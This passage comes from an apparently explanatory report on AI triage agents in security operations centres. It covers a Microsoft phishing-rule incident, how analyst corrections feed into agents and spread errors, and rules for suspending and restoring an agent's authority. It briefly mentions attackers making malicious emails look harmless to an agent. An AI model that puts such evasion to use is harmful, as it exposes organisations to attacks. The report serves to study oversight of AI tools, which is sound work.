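| 7 Feb, 02:22 | Some affected customers have sent fresh reports of quarantined mail |
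| 7 Feb, 20:20 | Microsoft names the updated rule as the preliminary cause |
| 9 Feb, 23:34 | A fault in unblocking links is delaying the release |
| 12 Feb, 00:31 | Microsoft confirms that the wrongful quarantining has stopped |
| 12 Feb, 14:00 | The incident ends |

The first update came 15 hours after the incident began and relied on information from support, so customers probably noticed the error before Microsoft's monitoring detected it. Customers' administrators could do little themselves. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* reports that high-confidence phishing verdicts overrode most of the settings administrators use to allow trusted senders.

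Microsoft first corrected the problem by allowing the links it knew about. The new reports a day later suggest that this didn't cover everything the rule was catching. Microsoft didn't mention withdrawing the rule in any of its updates. That would have been a more direct correction, though it might also have let real phishing through. Microsoft said afterwards that it was reviewing how it introduces such rules.

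The order of the steps matters too. In an earlier incident, a filter misjudged links contained in other links. Microsoft's *MO1148487* says the company found more than 6,000 affected links and planned to unblock them before replaying the messages. If it had replayed the messages first, the filter could have caught them again.

There seems to be no equally detailed public account of how a SOC or vendor corrected a triage agent's error. The best 2026 material covers how agents learn from corrections.

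### How corrections return to the tool

A trained classifier learns from analysts' corrections when its developers add the corrected labels to the training data and retrain it. One wrong label among 100,000 usually has little effect, but removing its influence requires retraining.

Language-model agents can instead store corrections as written instructions. In Microsoft's phishing agent, a correction is only an audit record until the analyst chooses to use it to teach the agent. The software then turns the analyst's comment into a lesson, checks it against earlier feedback, and lets the analyst preview it before saving. An analyst with permission to manage alerts can add a lesson, but only a security administrator can reject one, and administrators have to manage lessons one at a time.

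The check for conflicts keeps the earlier lesson in place. Suppose an analyst teaches the agent that file-sharing emails from a certain supplier are legitimate. An intruder later takes over an account at the supplier and sends malicious links from it. If another analyst tries to teach the agent that these emails are phishing, the software may report a conflict. The analyst then has to reword the new lesson or ask an administrator to reject the old one, and the agent can keep dismissing the emails until then.

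*REFINE* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Baidu, also stores triage expertise as written instructions, and revises them when analysts' verdicts differ from the agent's. A revision must keep recall for high-risk alerts at 100% on the cases used to develop it. This constraint is sensible, but it depends on the labels being correct. If an analyst has marked an attack as harmless, the agent can dismiss it under the revised instructions and still score 100%.

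An agent can also learn from past cases directly, as Elastic's agents do from 30 days of closures on the same rule. The analyst can add a note on why the agent was wrong, which is useful because a corrected verdict alone doesn't explain the mistake. But the agents learn from wrong closures too. Suppose an analyst wrongly closes one attack alert as harmless, and the rule raises $k$ similar attack alerts over the next 30 days. Let $s$ be the chance that the earlier closure makes the agent dismiss a similar alert that it would otherwise have escalated, and $a$ the chance that an analyst approves the dismissal. The first mistake then directly causes an average of

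$$R = k\,s\,a$$

further mistakes before it drops out of the 30-day window. With four similar alerts, $s$ at 0.5 and $a$ at 0.6, $R$ is 1.2. Each mistake more than replaces itself, so the wrong verdict can persist long after the original case has dropped out.

### Checks on a correction

Having a second analyst approve corrections would lower $a$. If $a$ fell from 0.6 to 0.2, $R$ would fall to 0.4 and the mistakes would tend to die out. The second analyst should judge the case before seeing the first one's correction. To save time, the SOC could require a second approval only for corrections that lead to more dismissals, since analysts check escalations anyway.

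An expiry date limits how long a correction can do damage. Shortening Elastic's window to 10 days would also reduce $R$ to 0.4 if the alerts were evenly spread, but it would discard about two thirds of the useful history. The software could prompt the owner of each stored instruction to renew it every 90 days, with recent cases attached. Deleting the instructions automatically might bring back errors they had fixed.

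Microsoft's documentation for the phishing agent describes the preview and the conflict check, but not a second approver, an expiry date or a replay of past cases. A customer who wants those has to arrange them separately.

To replay past cases, the SOC runs the tool on stored evidence with and without the correction and compares the verdicts. Suppose the SOC tests the lesson about the supplier on 2,000 harmless emails and 60 malicious ones. The lesson removes 38 false alarms but makes the agent dismiss one malicious email, sent from a hijacked supplier account. The SOC should rewrite the lesson, perhaps limiting it to links that lead to the supplier's usual file-sharing site, and test it again.

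The SOC should run each version several times and set aside for testing some cases that nobody used to write the correction. Even if the agent catches all 60 malicious emails, its miss rate on similar emails could still be as high as about 5% (the 95% upper confidence limit).

### When to narrow or suspend a tool's authority

The criteria should be in writing before anything goes wrong, because a team that depends on a tool will find reasons to keep it running. These are examples:

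| Event | Restriction | Condition for lifting it |
|---|---|---|
| One severe miss | People approve dismissals of similar alerts | The team has found and corrected the cause |
| The upper limit of the estimated error rate exceeds the agreed bound | The tool gets no new authority, and reviewers check more decisions | A larger sample brings the limit below the bound |
| The lower limit exceeds the agreed bound | The tool stops dismissing alerts by itself | The corrected tool passes a replay, planted attacks and a new sample |
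| A data source fails | The tool can't dismiss alerts that depend on it | The data is back and the tool's searches no longer cover the gap |

The two limits need different responses because they support different conclusions. Suppose the SOC tolerates five wrong dismissals per 10,000 and checks 6,000 dismissals in a month. If reviewers find one missed attack in that sample, the 95% upper limit is about eight per 10,000. The tool may still be within the bound, but reviewers can no longer show this from the sample. They would have to find seven missed attacks to be 95% confident that the tool has exceeded the bound.

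If the sample covers 2% of the month's dismissals, waiting until reviewers find seven missed attacks would mean that the tool had missed about 350. One severe miss should therefore be enough to restrict the tool, even though a single case is weak evidence of its error rate. Until someone knows the cause, the same failure could happen again tomorrow. The restriction should cover the alerts that might share the cause, and the team can narrow it as the investigation rules some of them out.

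Software should apply the restriction for a failed data source automatically, since the failure may happen at night. Before stopping a tool completely, the SOC should decide who will read the incidents it would have triaged. For example, pausing Microsoft's phishing agent halts all its triage, including work in progress, and it doesn't process new incidents until someone resumes it.

### What suspension costs

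A SOC may no longer have enough people to take over from the tool. *100 Wrong Verdicts a Day*, published by D3 Security, which sells automated triage software, describes a common sales pitch in which the buyer stands down five first-line analysts. The savings appear at once, but the budget does not show the loss of the checks those analysts made. The piece is vendor marketing and does not measure how many teams have made such cuts.

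Microsoft says triaging an alert about a reported email by hand can take up to 30 minutes. At that rate, 100 reported emails a day would take 50 hours, or more than six analysts working eight-hour shifts. If the company has kept only two analysts, they can triage 32 emails a day, and the backlog grows by 68 a day.

Suppose 12 of the 100 emails are malicious and analysts recognise 80% of the malicious ones they read. If they read 32 emails chosen at random, they will catch about three of the 12 that day. Leaving a malicious email unread gives an intruder as much time as wrongly dismissing it, so an agent that still catches six of the 12 would do better, even though nobody would normally accept a 50% miss rate.

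The SOC can often avoid this choice by no longer letting the agent close emails but still using it to sort them. Suppose the faulty agent flags 12 emails, six of them malicious. The two analysts read those first, then 20 of the others at random, and catch about six malicious emails instead of three. This works only if the agent's ranking still has some value. If an attacker has learned how to make malicious emails look harmless to the agent, sorting by its verdict puts those emails last, and random order may be safer.

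Restricting the tool on one kind of alert also takes far less staff time than suspending it entirely. On the invented day, reading all 10,000 alerts at ten minutes each would take about 1,670 hours. If one detection rule produces 150 of them, people can read those in 25 hours. A SOC should calculate these hours for each alert type in advance and arrange extra staff, perhaps from an outside monitoring company, for the types its own staff couldn't cover.

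### Restoring authority in stages

After the corrected tool passes a replay, the SOC can run it on live alerts while people make the decisions without seeing its verdicts. This tests the tool on evidence that the stored cases may lack. The SOC can then let the tool dismiss a random tenth of the restricted alerts, with reviewers checking most of those dismissals, and gradually raise the tool's share.

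Each step needs a condition as well as a date. For example, the SOC could require 300 randomly chosen dismissals of that alert type without a missed attack, which would suggest that at most about 1% of dismissals are wrong. It could also require a test with planted attacks to measure the miss rate. If an alert type is so rare that 300 dismissals may take months, the SOC could keep human approval permanently, since reading a few alerts a week takes little time.

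The team should also watch other alert types during this period. The Gmail error began within a day of the Adobe correction, and a test limited to Adobe emails would have missed it, whether or not the two were connected.
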